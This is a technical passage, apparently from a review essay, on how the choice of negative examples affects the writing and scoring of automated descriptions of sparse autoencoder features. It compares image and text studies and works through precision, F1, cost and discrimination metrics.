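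The experts did much worse than Delphi on the same features, which a ceiling can't explain. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%, while the experts' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A judge that applied the longer description correctly would still accept every text with "so far" and would lose points only on negatives containing the extra phrases, which are probably rare. The judge therefore seems to have misapplied the longer description. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger judge might have done better.

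Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge that their scores penalise qualifications and edge cases. The agent could see its score while it worked, and its descriptions became more like Delphi's. On one feature, it made 45 attempts at rewording its description, without running any new tests, for a gain of 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Some of that advantage may come from picking the luckiest of several noisy scores, but the result suggests that neither method had reached the highest possible score.

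The study is therefore better evidence against the scores than against hypothesis testing. It doesn't prove that the agent's or the experts' descriptions were more accurate, since that claim rests mainly on the researchers' own manual checks. Someone could separate the two explanations by asking people to predict activations from the descriptions, using texts that fit one description but not the other. If the more precise descriptions still did worse, the judge would not be the cause of their low scores.

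### Cost per feature

Testing a draft takes more computation than writing one because each round needs new texts, new activations and another revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for a one-shot description. The table extends the reported figures to an SAE with 16 million features, the size of the largest one that Gao and colleagues trained. The MAIA figures come from *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which reran MAIA on two vision models and had to repeat the experiment for some neurons that the first attempt left without a description.

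| Method | Model | Cost per feature | Cost for 16 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, measured | GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | About $98,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, estimated | GPT-5.4 | $0.12 | About $2 million |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6 million to $27 million |
| MAIA | GPT-4o | $0.65 and $1.16 | $10 million and $19 million |

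An agent with more freedom can use far more tokens. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with no budget limit. On 25 features, it reached an input score of 94.0%, slightly above DAFI's 91.4%, but used 13.3 million tokens per feature instead of 0.76 million. With token use this high, a sensible plan is to describe every feature once and save the loop for those that matter, such as features in a safety monitor.

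### Hypotheses the agent never considers

The more serious objection is that an agent tests only the descriptions it has thought of. All four revisions for the French feature still mention technology. A sentence of informal French about cooking would show whether the technology theme is necessary, but an agent that assumes it is has no reason to write one. Its controls could all behave as predicted even if the description was too narrow.

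Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples. They let it send a set of images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes what the images have in common without the earlier experiments in its context. This protects against reading the results too favourably, but it doesn't help if the set lacks the images needed to refute the description.

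Another defence is to start with more varied hypotheses. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's first description into separate meanings and revises each using activation feedback. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses a tree-based method. Parkhamchuk and Payne also gave their agent random texts and weaker activations, which they found kept it from focusing too much on patterns that appear only at the strongest activations. Random examples are useful here because they are chosen without reference to any hypothesis.

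DAFI can search more systematically by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}" and recording which ones activate the feature. For a single feature, this takes about an eighth of the processing of the corpus scan that Liu and colleagues used for comparison. The search found activating tokens missing from the available corpus examples. Descriptions starting from this search reached an input score of 88.5% after revision, a little below the 91.4% for those starting from corpus examples.

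A search over single tokens can miss a feature that depends on context. A feature for "don't stop" would stay inactive on "The stop", so the search would not show that "stop" matters. DAFI can switch to the template "Don't {token}", which would find the feature, but only if something prompts it to try a negation.

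## Which negatives produce better descriptions

Random sampling, retrieval and generation have each produced good descriptions of particular features. To find out which works best in general, a researcher has to describe the same features with each kind of negative and score all the descriptions on the same test. Meissen and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented the most direct comparison of this kind at an ICLR workshop in April 2026. Their comparison covers only images and doesn't include negatives chosen to test a draft description.

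### Five kinds of prompt on three image collections

Meissen and colleagues used computer-generated faces, patches of microscope slides from patients with head and neck cancer, and satellite images from ten European countries. The vision model DINOv3 turned each face and satellite image into a single vector, and UNI2, a specialist vision model, did the same for each tissue patch. An SAE then converted each vector into 512 features, or 768 for tissue.

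GPT-4.1 wrote a short label for each feature from a prompt containing activating images. The prompt also included either no negatives, random negatives, negatives from one of the two steer-then-retrieve searches, or ConceptDecoder's generated pairs. A repeat of the face experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, as the explainer. GPT-4.1 judged all the labels on the balanced test sets described earlier. The table gives the average F1 in per cent.

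| Negatives in the prompt | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Retrieved by concept activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Retrieved by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Meissen and colleagues treat a difference as real only if it is at least 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite images. By that standard, random negatives scored higher than no negatives on faces and satellite images, but their 0.6-point gain on tissue is below the threshold. Counterfactuals scored higher than random negatives only on faces with GPT-4.1, by 1.3 points. They scored lower by 2.2 points on faces with Qwen, 4.4 on satellite images and 7.9 on tissue. Retrieved negatives scored between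 4.3 and 8.2 points below random ones.

### What an F1 in the sixties means here

Under the usual definition of F1, a label that fits every image would get 67% on a balanced test, which would make most of these results look poor. Meissen and colleagues seem to use a different version, because some of their labels have an F1 below both their precision and their recall. That is impossible if all three measures describe only the activating images, but it can happen if they compute each measure separately for activating and inactive images and average the two. A label that fits every image then gets an F1 of only 33%, while random guessing still gets about 50%.

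The label "Old Wooden Interior Background", for example, had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. A judge that accepted about a tenth of the activating images and none of the inactive ones would produce roughly these figures. The label was far too narrow, and its F1 for the activating images alone would have been below 0.2.

With this kind of averaging, recall on a balanced test equals accuracy, the share of images that the judge classified correctly. For faces with GPT-4.1, accuracy was 64.0% without negatives, 67.5% with random negatives and 69.2% with counterfactuals. On tissue, it was 69.6% without negatives and 69.2% with random ones. Random negatives slightly lowered accuracy on tissue even though they slightly raised F1, so there is no good evidence that they helped there.

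Random negatives helped Qwen, the small model, by 14.0 points and GPT-4.1 by 3.9, which left Qwen's labels scoring a point higher than GPT-4.1's. Without negatives, Qwen probably wrote quite a few labels like "a person's face", which fits every image in the collection. Its average precision (57.9%) was lower than its average recall (61.5%), and on a balanced test this version of precision falls below recall only if the judge does worse than chance or gives the same answer for every image. Random negatives rule out labels that broad, which may be why they helped Qwen more.

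Other choices in the prompt mattered about as much as the negatives. Going from one example image to 24 raised F1 by 12.7 points on faces, 3.8 on tissue and 6.3 on satellite images. Using only the more strongly activating faces, instead of faces from nearly the whole positive range, raised F1 by up to 5.7 points.

### How secure the small differences are

The 0.6-point threshold for faces comes from a t-test that uses the 0.33-point standard deviation between draws of test images:

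2.78 × √2 × 0.33 / √5 ≈ 0.6

Here 2.78 is the critical value, √2 allows for noise in both methods, and √5 assumes that each method's score is an average over five runs. If each score in the table comes from a single run, the √5 drops out and the thresholds rise to about 1.3 for faces, 2.0 for tissue and 1.1 for satellite images. The counterfactuals' lead of 1.3 points on faces is then about equal to the threshold. Their losses on tissue and satellite images exceed the thresholds under either assumption.

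The calculation also leaves out the noise from choosing different images for the prompt. Meissen and colleagues tested random negatives on faces in two experiments, apparently with the same settings, and got 65.0% and 65.9%. On satellite images, the best prompt layout scored 71.1% and the best activation range 71.2% when each was tested separately. The final comparison used both, but random negatives scored only 69.6%. Either the two settings work badly together or the scores vary by more than the thresholds allow. A lead of 1.3 points could disappear if the experiment were repeated.

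### Retrieved negatives that were worse than none

With GPT-4.1, both kinds of retrieval scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below a prompt with no negatives on all three collections. With Qwen, they scored about six points above the prompt with no negatives, perhaps because even bad negatives stopped the model from writing "a person's face".

The drop suggests that the retrieved images misled GPT-4.1, since it could have ignored images that were merely uninformative and written much the same label as before. The prompt says that the negatives must lack the concept. If some of them contain it, the right answer breaks that rule, and the explainer has to find another difference. For example, if beards appear in both groups, it might answer "outdoor lighting".

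The search makes such negatives likely because it didn't exclude images on which the target feature was active and its target was close to the cut-off. The target was closest to the cut-off on faces, followed by satellite images and then tissue. If this were the main problem, retrieval should have lost the most on faces and the least on tissue. Compared with random negatives, the embedding search lost 6.2 points on faces, 7.8 on satellite images and 5.0 on tissue. Tissue fits the prediction, but faces and satellite images are in the wrong order. Three collections that differ in many other ways can't show whether this is the main problem, but rerunning the search with a target at the median of the negatives could.

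The low scores in the Microsoft comparison are evidence against retrieving negatives without a filter, but weaker evidence against near negatives that a researcher has checked. The scores seem to conflict with the gains from near negatives that Bouanani and colleagues reported, but their search rejected images with above-average activation, and they didn't test random negatives.

### Choosing the better label for each feature

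Labels made with random negatives and with counterfactuals had similar average scores on faces, but the two labels for the same feature often scored very differently. Meissen and colleagues counted how many features each method labelled with an F1 above 0.75, using GPT-4.1.

| Result for the face features | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Both methods above 0.75 | 116 |
| Only random negatives above 0.75 | 60 |
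| Only counterfactuals above 0.75 | 54 |
| Neither method above 0.75 | 281 |

Labels written using random negatives passed this mark for 176 features and those written using counterfactuals for 170, although counterfactuals had the higher average. For more than half of the features, neither method produced a label that passed.

Keeping the higher-scoring label for each feature raises the average to 72.1%. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods partly complement each other. If they do, a researcher who can afford it should run both. But keeping the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even if the methods are equally good for every feature. The size of the gain shows how far apart the scores were, because the higher of two numbers is their mean plus half the gap between them:

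72.1 = (65.9 + 67.2)/2 + gap/2, so the average gap is about 11 points

To interpret this, we need to know how far apart two labels from the same method would be. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough guide from text. GPT-4o wrote ten labels for each of 20 SAE features of restaurant reviews, with a new sample of the same kinds of examples each time. The median F1 was 0.79 for each feature's best label and 0.53 for its worst.

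Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a spread of 26 points implies a standard deviation of about 8.4. Two labels from the same procedure would then differ by about 9.5 points on average, and keeping the better one would gain about 4.7 points over their mean. Combining random negatives and counterfactuals gained 5.5 points over their mean, so most of that gain could come from having two attempts instead of one. This comparison is rough because the text experiment used other models and a different kind of test. The right baseline would be to write two labels per face feature from different random negatives and keep the better one.

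Van der Ben and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about choosing a method feature by feature. They redrew the activating examples and measured how much of the variation in detection scores came from stable differences between features. The share was 18% for one language model and 7% for the other, so a single detection score is a poor basis for deciding that a particular feature needs counterfactuals.

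### Checking against known attributes

The SAE features have no known correct labels, so a high score shows only that the judge can use a label to predict activations. Meissen and colleagues therefore also tested the pipeline on the probes for 14 known face attributes. The average F1 was 85.2% for labels written with random negatives, 87.5% for labels written with counterfactuals, and 88.2% for the true attribute names. The true names score below 100% because the probes make mistakes.

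Counterfactuals closed about three-quarters of the gap between random negatives and the true names, which is a good result for them. With only 14 concepts, though, the average is noisier. If the scoring errors for different concepts are independent, the standard deviation grows from 0.33 points to about

0.33 × √(512/14) ≈ 2.0

so a lead of 2.3 points may not be real.

Some labels contain errors that are not visible in the average score. With random negatives, the explainer labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "headphones" as "Wearing a headset with microphone". It probably added "no head coverings" to its label for "dark hair" because some of the random negatives showed people in hats or scarves. A counterfactual showing the same uncovered head with lighter hair would have ruled out that addition. Even so, the random-negative labels scored on average only three points below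 the true names. The next section considers whether a balanced test of this kind also favours random negatives.

### Why counterfactuals won only on faces

Meissen and colleagues attribute the results to the kind of concept in each image collection. In their account, concepts in face images are local and can be removed, while concepts in tissue and satellite images often span the whole image.

Some of their own examples don't fit a simple division between local and global concepts. The best counterfactual labels for faces included "Nighttime outdoor lighting" (95%), "Warm yellow/orange colour cast" (89%) and "Forest Environment Background" (88%). In the tissue collection, image pairs led to "High nuclear density" and "Blurred tissue architecture" (both 95%). All these labels describe the whole image or most of it.

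A better explanation is that counterfactuals work when the rest of the image can stay the same. A generator can show the same face by day and by night, but it can't make a comparable change to an image of open water. The examples only partly support this, because Meissen and colleagues picked them for their high scores and give no random-negative scores for the same features. A proper test would sort all 512 face features into local and global ones and compare the two kinds of negative within each group.

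When Qwen was the explainer, random negatives beat counterfactuals on faces. The type of concept can't explain this either, since the features were the same. Qwen seems to have been bad at comparing pairs. In an earlier experiment, placing each positive right beside a negative, instead of showing two separate grids, lowered Qwen's score from 59.0% to 50.1%, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 59.9% to 56.9%. Counterfactual pairs are useful only if the explainer notices the small difference within each pair. Both explainers date from 2025, and newer models may be better at this.

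The prompt layout might have disadvantaged counterfactuals on faces. The final comparison used the best layout from earlier experiments, which for faces was two grids, one of positives and one of negatives, so the explainer had to work out which images were paired. For tissue and satellite images, the best layout alternated positives and negatives, with instructions to focus on the most noticeable change between the two images. That suits matched pairs well, but counterfactuals still lost on both collections, so the layout doesn't explain those losses.

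A poor generator could still explain why counterfactuals lost by the widest margin on the tissue collection. Meissen and colleagues give no fidelity figures for PixCell-256, the generator they used there.

The positives may also help explain why counterfactuals did worse in two collections. ConceptDecoder generates the positives too and steers them to a high activation, while the other prompts used real images. An experiment with real images shows that very high activations are a problem in exactly those two collections.

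| Real positives in the prompt | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best activation range | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Most extreme activations | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Difference | −0.9 | −6.3 | −6.2 |

Meissen and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers and a lack of variety. For example, a feature for pale staining may be most active on an empty slide, which is pale but isn't a typical example. If steering to a high target also produces atypical positives, the labels would suffer even with perfect negatives. Varying the high target while keeping the low one fixed would show how much this affects the labels.

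No single explanation accounts for all four columns of the main results. The type of concept probably matters, but the comparison also changed the generator, the layout and the positives, so we can't isolate its effect.

### Text experiments that vary the explainer's negatives

There is no equivalent five-way comparison for text. EleutherAI gives no scores for Delphi's explainer with and without near negatives.

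Movva and colleagues wanted to find out what predicts an outcome, such as a restaurant's rating, from the text of its reviews. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome and had GPT-4o label them. Each prompt contained ten texts from the top tenth of the feature's positive activation range and ten from the bottom tenth. The weakly activating texts served as negatives, even though the feature was slightly active on them.

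They compared this with the more common method of using the strongest examples plus random texts. F1 did not differ significantly between the two on 100 features of restaurant reviews. The judge's test used weakly activating texts as its negatives, which if anything should have favoured the prompts that also used them. Other changes to the procedure had clearer effects.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on F1 |
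|---|---|
| Strongest examples and random texts, instead of strong and weak activations | Not significant |
| One list sorted by activation, instead of separate positives and negatives | −0.06 |
| One candidate label, instead of the best of three | −0.04 |
| 10 examples in total, instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 examples in total, instead of 20 | None |

The second row is the most relevant to negatives. Telling the explainer clearly which texts were positive and which were negative mattered more than where the negatives came from. It is hard to say how general that result is, because both sources were easy to use and neither involved a search for near misses.

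The recipe with random texts produced more specific labels, with higher precision and lower recall. The negatives may have played no part in this, because the positives changed at the same time. Movva and colleagues attribute the change to the positives, since a feature's strongest examples often share some narrow property. Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied only the positives, in prompts that had no negatives. The text experiment is therefore weak evidence that random and weakly activating negatives are about equally good, and it doesn't show whether either is better than using no negatives.

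Studies of agents that write their own test texts don't fill this gap. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent used matched controls and produced better descriptions than a one-shot approach, but it also wrote new positives, considered several hypotheses and made several attempts. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

### Features that need a different kind of evidence

The best negatives for a text feature probably also depend on what the feature does. Researchers often distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model more or less likely to produce particular words next. Abstract features, which represent broader ideas, tend to be in the model's middle layers.

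*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) builds this distinction into its prompts. The paper describes features of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The explainer receives ten activating texts, a list of the words whose probability the feature raises or lowers, and the feature's layer. It relies mainly on the texts for input features, mainly on the word list for output features, and on both for abstract ones. It uses the layer only to break ties. Descriptions of output features take the form "Say X" or "Don't Say X".

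Better negatives can do little to improve the description of an output feature. Suppose a feature raises the probability of the word "however". It may fire at the end of sentences about football, tax or chemistry, because a contrast could follow any of them. An inactive sentence about football shows that football isn't the cause, but it doesn't reveal "however", which may not appear in any of the examples. A list of the words the feature makes more likely shows this directly. In the manual check by Parkhamchuk and Payne, seven of the 19 failed descriptions were for output features.

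For input features, the right negatives depend on how much of the text affects whether the feature fires. Suppose one feature fires on the word "pepper", another on "and" in "salt and pepper", and a third anywhere in a recipe. Random text is enough to describe the first, since it shows that other words don't activate the feature. For the second, the explainer needs texts with "and" in other phrases, or it may write "the word 'and'". For the third, furniture assembly instructions would be more useful than either kind of negative, because they share a recipe's style but not its subject. A pipeline that always uses the same kind of negative will suit some of these features better than others.

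### How far the image results apply to text

The ranking in the image comparison is unlikely to carry over to text unchanged, and random negatives are likely to be less effective there. Each face activates about 20 of the SAE's 512 features, so the average feature is active on roughly 4% of the images, whereas most of the text features that Paulo and colleagues studied are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Random faces are also fairly close negatives already, because all the images show a face in a similar position, while two random excerpts of web text may share only a few common words.

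Retrieval should be easier in text than in images. A researcher can search a corpus of millions of excerpts for a particular word and find plenty of sentences that use it in another sense. The image comparison represented each picture as a single vector, so researchers could not search directly for one detail in a different setting.

Counterfactuals are also easier to control in text because a researcher can change a single word, whereas ConceptDecoder had to redraw the whole image. But concepts without a clear opposite raise the same doubts in text.

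These are reasons to run the experiment on text, but they can't replace its results. Two findings from images seem likely to hold for text too. First, negatives help most when the explainer would otherwise describe what all the data has in common, as Qwen apparently did. Second, choosing a negative that is close to the positives doesn't help if it also contains the concept.

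## Which negatives give a fair score

The image comparison ranks descriptions by how well a judge can use them to tell positives from negatives, with equal numbers of each. A description can score well because it is accurate or because the negatives are easy to reject. Harder negatives would distinguish these two cases, but they can also lower the score of an accurate description.

### From a balanced test to the whole corpus

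Suppose a description fits every input that activates a feature and 1% of the inputs that don't. On a test with 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the judge accepts all the positives and, on average, one negative, so precision is 100/101, or about 99%. Now suppose the feature fires on 0.1% of inputs and someone uses the description to search 100,000 of them. The judge accepts the 100 that activate the feature and 1% of the other 99,900, or 999, so precision is 100/1,099, or about 9%.

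In general, let π be the share of inputs that activate the feature, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of inactive inputs that the judge accepts. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A balanced test sets π to one half. The table keeps r at 100% and f at 1% and changes only π.

| Share of inputs that activate the feature | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 99% |
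| 4% (about the average for the face features) | 81% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Meissen and colleagues balance their tests to save tokens and to make an F1 of 0.5 correspond to guessing, which makes features easier to compare. But balancing also makes the differences between descriptions look smaller. If a second description has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its precision on the balanced test is 99.9%, less than one point better than the first. In the corpus, its precision is 50%, compared with 9% for the first.

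Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on π, so a researcher who reports both lets readers work out the precision for any use. But a small false-alarm rate is hard to measure. If the judge accepts none of n random negatives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100 negatives, that is 3%, and the description of a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs would then have a precision of about 3%. A description can therefore get a perfect score on the usual test and still be wrong almost every time it applies. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 random negatives with no false alarms.

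### Wrong labels that correlate with the right one

More random negatives make the estimate of precision more accurate, but they don't help much in ruling out a wrong label that nearly always occurs with the right one. The formula given earlier for such a label's score, c × ϕ, comes from an appendix in which Meissen and colleagues discuss the limits of their metric.

Let Y mean that an input contains the true concept, L that the wrong label applies to it, and A that the feature is active. Two assumptions keep the algebra short:

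P(L | Y) = P(Y | L) = c

P(A | Y) = P(Y | A) = ϕ

The first makes the wrong label and the true concept equally good predictors of each other. The second gives the correct label the same precision and recall, so its F1 is ϕ. The wrong label's recall is the share of activating inputs to which it applies. If the feature's errors are unrelated to the wrong label, this is

P(L | A) = P(L | Y) P(Y | A) + P(L | not Y) P(not Y | A)

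The last term covers inputs on which the feature fires without the concept and the wrong label happens to apply. Meissen and colleagues leave it out, which is reasonable when the feature makes few errors or the label seldom applies without the concept. That leaves

recall ≈ c × ϕ

The same steps in the other direction give the precision:

P(A | L) ≈ P(A | Y) P(Y | L) = ϕ × c

Precision and recall are equal, so F1 is also c × ϕ.

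With c = 0.8 and ϕ = 0.9, the wrong label scores 0.72, the same as a correct label for a less reliable feature with ϕ = 0.72. This ambiguity weakens one of the paper's own checks. On the 14 known face attributes, labels written with random negatives scored only three points below the true names, which Meissen and colleagues take as evidence that the score is faithful. But the gap would be roughly the same if every label were slightly wrong, with c at about 0.97. "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick may be one such label.

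The value of c depends on the test as well as on the concepts. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the faces with blonde hair, and 95 of the 100 positives also have pale skin. If 5 of 100 random negatives have pale skin, the label "pale skin" has precision, recall and F1 of 0.95. If the negatives are instead 100 pale faces with dark hair, the judge accepts them all, so precision falls to 95/195 and F1 to 0.64. The label "blonde hair" gets a perfect score on both tests. The hard negatives widen the gap between the correct and incorrect labels from 0.05 to 0.36 because they break the correlation between pale skin and blonde hair, which the random negatives preserve.

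### Tests built from close negatives

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to text. They say that generated explanations tend to be too broad and ignore features that respond to several unrelated things. To address the excessive breadth, they search for sentences similar to the activating ones and use them as negatives. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, these negatives are meant to correct the detection test's bias towards recall. Ma and colleagues found that scoring with close negatives exposed biases in existing description methods.

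They also changed the explainer to write a structured description made of components instead of one free sentence, and a tree-based procedure refines the description over several rounds. Both changes improved the descriptions. A component format suits features with several meanings, such as Zhang and Wang's imagined feature for Socrates and Los Angeles, which would get a component for each. It could also make a hard test more useful. If the judge wrongly accepts a sentence about Plato, the researcher knows that the philosophy component needs narrowing and can leave the other alone.

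In an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured how much scores fall. They trained SAEs on eight language models and randomly sampled 100 active features from each. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each wrote one-sentence descriptions and judged the other's. The hard negatives were excerpts that activated a feature with a similar decoder vector but not the target feature.

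The score was AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random positive as more likely to activate the feature than a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table covers ordinary SAEs.

| Model studied | Qwen describes, random negatives | Qwen describes, hard negatives | Mistral describes, random negatives | Mistral describes, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
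| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

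Hard negatives lowered the score for every model and both pairings of explainer and judge, by 4 to 16 points. They also removed some apparent differences. With random negatives, Qwen's descriptions averaged 3.5 points more than Mistral's, but with hard negatives the two were level. The judge changed along with the explainer, so the original lead may not have come from the descriptions. Gemma-2-9B's features looked 6 to 8 points easier to describe than GPT-2's with random negatives, but no easier with hard ones.

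The scores stayed well above chance, unlike those in EleutherAI's 2024 test of similar features. This is probably in part because Delisle and Tan required the target feature to be inactive on the negative examples. The two tests also used different models and scores.

The choice of negatives can affect which SAE looks better. In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activations. Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE with that direction removed and adding it back afterwards. They compared this SAE with an ordinary one on the 100 features whose removal damaged each model's predictions most. For GPT-2, when Mistral wrote the feature descriptions, the modified SAE scored 0.715 against the ordinary SAE's 0.665 on random negatives, but 0.619 against 0.629 on hard negatives. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, the modified SAE scored much higher on both.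 For Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary SAE led by about 10 points on random negatives and about 19 on hard ones.

The reversal for GPT-2 is too small to rely on. Delisle and Tan give a confidence interval only for random negatives, and it extends about four points on either side. The change for Llama is much larger and appears with both explainers.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

A hard test can also check whether a description distinguishes one feature from similar ones. *Descriptive Collision*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels. 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature, and about 40% share one with at least nine others.

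A label can be correct for more than one feature. More than half of the repeated labels appear in several layers, and two layers of a network may both have a feature for plural nouns. The labels also average only three words, and the experts sometimes put the missing detail in a separate note, such as that a "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra. McCann counted only the labels, so the 82.1% figure reflects how the experts labelled features more than a limit on what anyone could write. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often but didn't measure them.

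The proposed remedy is a discrimination score. For a feature f, the researcher first finds the k other features whose firing overlaps with it most, measured by Jaccard similarity:

J(f, g) = (number of texts on which both fire) / (number of texts on which at least one fires)

For each neighbour g, the researcher draws several pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. The judge reads only f's description and rates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher rating, averaged over the neighbours.

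The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" might have a neighbour that fires on the verb "stop" in other settings. One pair might be "don't stop the music" and "they stop for lunch at noon". The description "the word 'stop'" fits both texts, so the judge has no reason to prefer either, and the score will be near 0.5. The description "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" fits only the first, so the score should be near 1.

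McCann defined this score but didn't run it. McCann estimates that it would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, with eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour, but seems to count a detection score as a single call to the judge. Those 32 pairs contain 64 texts, whereas Paulo and colleagues give their judge 200 excerpts per feature, so compute is probably not a good reason to avoid the test.

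McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. The label "plural nouns" would then lose 99% of its score on all 101 features that share it, including any it describes exactly. An explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead. The discrimination score is much better because it depends on what the description lets the judge predict.

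### High scores for partly random SAEs

If random negatives are too easy, even meaningless features might get descriptions that score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values and found that descriptions of their features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

GPT-4o mini described 200 random features from each kind of SAE, using up to 15 of the strongest activating texts for each feature. A separate instance of the same model then used each description to classify 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. The score is the share of texts it classified correctly.

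Easy negatives would explain the small gap in scores between partly random and fully trained SAEs. A feature in a partly random SAE might respond to a loose mixture of prices, dates and measurements. "Numbers and quantities" describes that feature badly, but it could still separate the activating texts from most random ones. A feature in a fully trained SAE that fires only on prices would get a similar score from an equally vague description.

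The result doesn't prove this explanation, though, because the baselines that scored well were less random than the word suggests. The 0.87 comes from SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That leaves each vector a learned part of length up to

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

out of a total length of 1. In Gemma 2 2B, where these vectors have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a lot of room. The encoder could also learn freely, and the encoder decides when a feature fires. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

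The partly random SAEs may therefore have learned real features. Or GPT-4o mini's mistakes may have kept both scores near 0.9 and hidden a difference. Scoring the same descriptions on close negatives would help to choose between these explanations. If the fully trained SAEs then scored higher, easy negatives would have been hiding the difference. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

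Even with hard negatives, a fair description score would probably not show whether the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and often got description scores similar to those for trained models. The activations of a random network still depend on the words it receives. If one of its features fires only on the word "music", the description "the word 'music'" is correct and would score well against hard negatives too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object more generally that such scores mix up the quality of the feature with the way researchers write and test its description.

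### How hard tests can be unfair

Retrieval tends to select mislabelled negatives, which lower the score of a correct description when used in a test. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that such negatives may be common. It found that features often don't activate on texts that closely resemble their activating examples, and that this happens more often in wider SAEs.

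Suppose a test has 100 positives and 100 close negatives, and 20 of the negatives contain the concept. The correct name for the concept also fits those 20, so its precision is 100/120 and its F1 is 0.91. A narrower description that excludes them but also misses 10 positives gets an F1 of 0.95. As with feature absorption, this ranking is suitable for predicting when the feature fires but not for naming the concept.

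The researcher can limit the damage by reading only the negatives that the judge accepted, since the others don't affect the score. If an accepted negative contains the concept, the researcher counts it as a miss by the feature, not an error in the description. This takes little reading, but it works only if the researcher decides what the concept is without relying on the draft description.

Hard tests also exaggerate rare confusions. If 1% of inactive inputs are close to the positives, a test made entirely of close negatives gives them 100 times their normal weight. That weighting suits a safety monitor, but the score is a poor guide to how well the explanation works on ordinary text.

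The most awkward problem is that "close" has no standard definition. Sentence embeddings, decoder vectors and overlap in firing each select different negatives, and McCann only conjectures that descriptions would rank in a similar order under all three. EleutherAI's scores rose steadily as it used less similar neighbours, so a researcher can get almost any score between those for the hardest negatives and for random ones by choosing how similar the negatives are. This also makes SAEs of different sizes difficult to compare. Features in a larger SAE tend to have closer neighbours, so their descriptions are tested against harder negatives even if they are equally good.

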